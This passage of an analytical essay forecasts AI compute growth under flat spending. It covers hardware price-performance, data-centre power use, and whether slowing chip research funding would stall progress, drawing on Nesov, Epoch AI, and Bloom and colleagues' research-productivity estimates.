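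That is six times the 2028 cost, or growth of a little under 1.1 times a year. Multiplying 1.1 by 1.4 gives about 1.55, so the second 2,000-fold gain arrives around 2045 instead of 2050. Nesov doesn't expect a smooth path, because he thinks a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would bankrupt many AI companies and spending would then recover from a lower level.

| Ten-year gain in compute | Price-performance grows 1.2× a year | 1.4× a year |
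|---|---|---|
| Largest system, at flat cost | 6× | 29× |
| All installed chips, at flat yearly investment | 13× | 50× |
| Largest system, with its cost growing 1.1× a year | 16× | 75× |

OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply slower growth in its compute from about 2028. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used these forecasts to estimate how the slowdown would affect models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's compute had grown at nearly the same rate.

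In the model, the two growth rates stay proportional. A time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If compute grew only 1.4 times a year, time horizons would double about every two years. The model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research on algorithms, so AI systems cannot speed up that research by doing the work themselves. If they can in practice, capabilities could keep improving quickly even if hardware improves slowly.

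### Power use at flat spending

Flat spending doesn't necessarily mean flat power use. For a system whose cost stays the same,

**growth in power = growth in price-performance ÷ growth in performance per watt**

Dividing Nesov's 1.4 by 1.26, EPRI's figure for annual growth in performance per watt across 47 GPUs, gives 1.11, so power use would rise 11% a year. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt system would have a 10-gigawatt successor in under seven years. That is slow compared with today, when the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

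Other estimates give quite different answers:

| Price-performance | Performance per watt | Change in power per year | Power after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (Nesov) | 1.26× (47 GPUs) | +11% | 2.9× |
| 1.4× (Nesov) | 1.28× (Epoch AI's 12-fold gain in ten years) | +9% | 2.4× |
| 1.3× | 1.3× | none | 1× |
| 1.41× (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.55× (the same study) | −9% | 0.4× |

Power falls in the last row because GPU prices rose much faster than power per GPU, which doubled only every 15 years. But the efficiency figure in that row includes the one-time jump from Tensor Cores. A rise in power is more likely if price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, because efficiency has recently grown more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

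Rising power use would also reduce the savings. The typical data centre described earlier has $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt and $14 billion of everything else. Suppose the hardware's price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and its energy efficiency by 1.26, while the rest costs the same per watt. After ten years, the same amount of computing would need $1.0 billion of hardware and $1.4 billion of everything else. Computing per dollar, counting both costs, would then rise 18-fold, or 1.34 times a year, compared with 29-fold for the hardware alone.

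Reusing old sites would recover part of the loss. Nesov describes a steady state in which one company spends $200 billion every two years, $140 billion of it on computing hardware and $60 billion on a new 5-gigawatt site. Once it can put new chips into existing buildings, the $60 billion can go towards expansion, and he thinks the company might slowly reach 10 gigawatts in the 2030s.

### Whether chip research would slow down too

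All these calculations treat hardware progress as independent of spending. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that steady improvement in chips takes exponentially growing research, which chip sales pay for. If sales level off, research does too, and progress might drop to almost nothing.

The first half of that objection has good evidence behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Their calculation uses the relation

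**growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers**

Transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues got an 8-fold fall with a narrow definition of whose research counts and a 26-fold fall with a broad one. Any recent slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

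But progress would not stop if research stopped growing. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would halve in ten years instead of dropping to zero. If the same pattern holds for price-performance, which is a stretch because Bloom and colleagues studied density, the effect would be:

| Number of researchers | Growth in price-performance at the start | Growth after ten years | Total gain over ten years |
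|---|---|---|---|
| Rises about 7% a year, as in the past | 1.4× a year | 1.4× a year | 29× |
| Stays constant | 1.4× a year | 1.19× a year | 12× |

The average over the decade is 1.28 times a year, close to the 1.3 row in the earlier table. Falling research productivity reduces the gains much more over longer periods. If it kept halving every ten years, all future gains would total only about 150-fold, and Nesov's second 2,000-fold gain would never happen. If research gets harder only as chips improve, not as time passes, that second gain would come after about 53 years.

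Research could keep growing even if sales stayed flat. Research effort grew by only about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in a decade. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, are 8% of its revenue, so it could double them at constant sales and still make a large profit. But Nvidia couldn't spend the same money on price cuts, so buyers would get less of the one-time gain from lower margins. Chip manufacturers and equipment makers would also have to fund more research.

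Nesov replied that semiconductor advances take many years, so the 2022–2030 boom has yet to affect efficiency and could support progress in the 2030s. TSMC's development time of five to seven years per node is consistent with this. He also doubted that spending would suddenly become decisive if it had not visibly driven recent progress. The commenter granted that phones and other products might fund enough transistor research, but expected most of the money to come from AI chips in future. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress in the later 2030s, but a weak reason to expect a sudden stop around 2030.

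Spending may also depend on hardware progress. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models a company without competitors that chooses how much to spend on training. Under the paper's default assumption about demand, the most the company can profitably spend grows in proportion to hardware efficiency. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold, that limit rises 4.1-fold a year, compared with threefold if hardware stalls.

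The paper compares these limits with the fivefold growth in training compute and concludes that developers are spending too much under that assumption. However, its formula for spending divides operations by hardware efficiency, so the 3.5-fold growth in training costs is a better comparison. That rate is below the limit if hardware keeps improving and above it if hardware stalls. A stall in chips would therefore give developers a reason to slow the growth of their spending, though the model would still allow rapid growth as long as algorithms kept improving. The effect reverses if developers run out of training data, because better hardware then lets them do the same training for less money.
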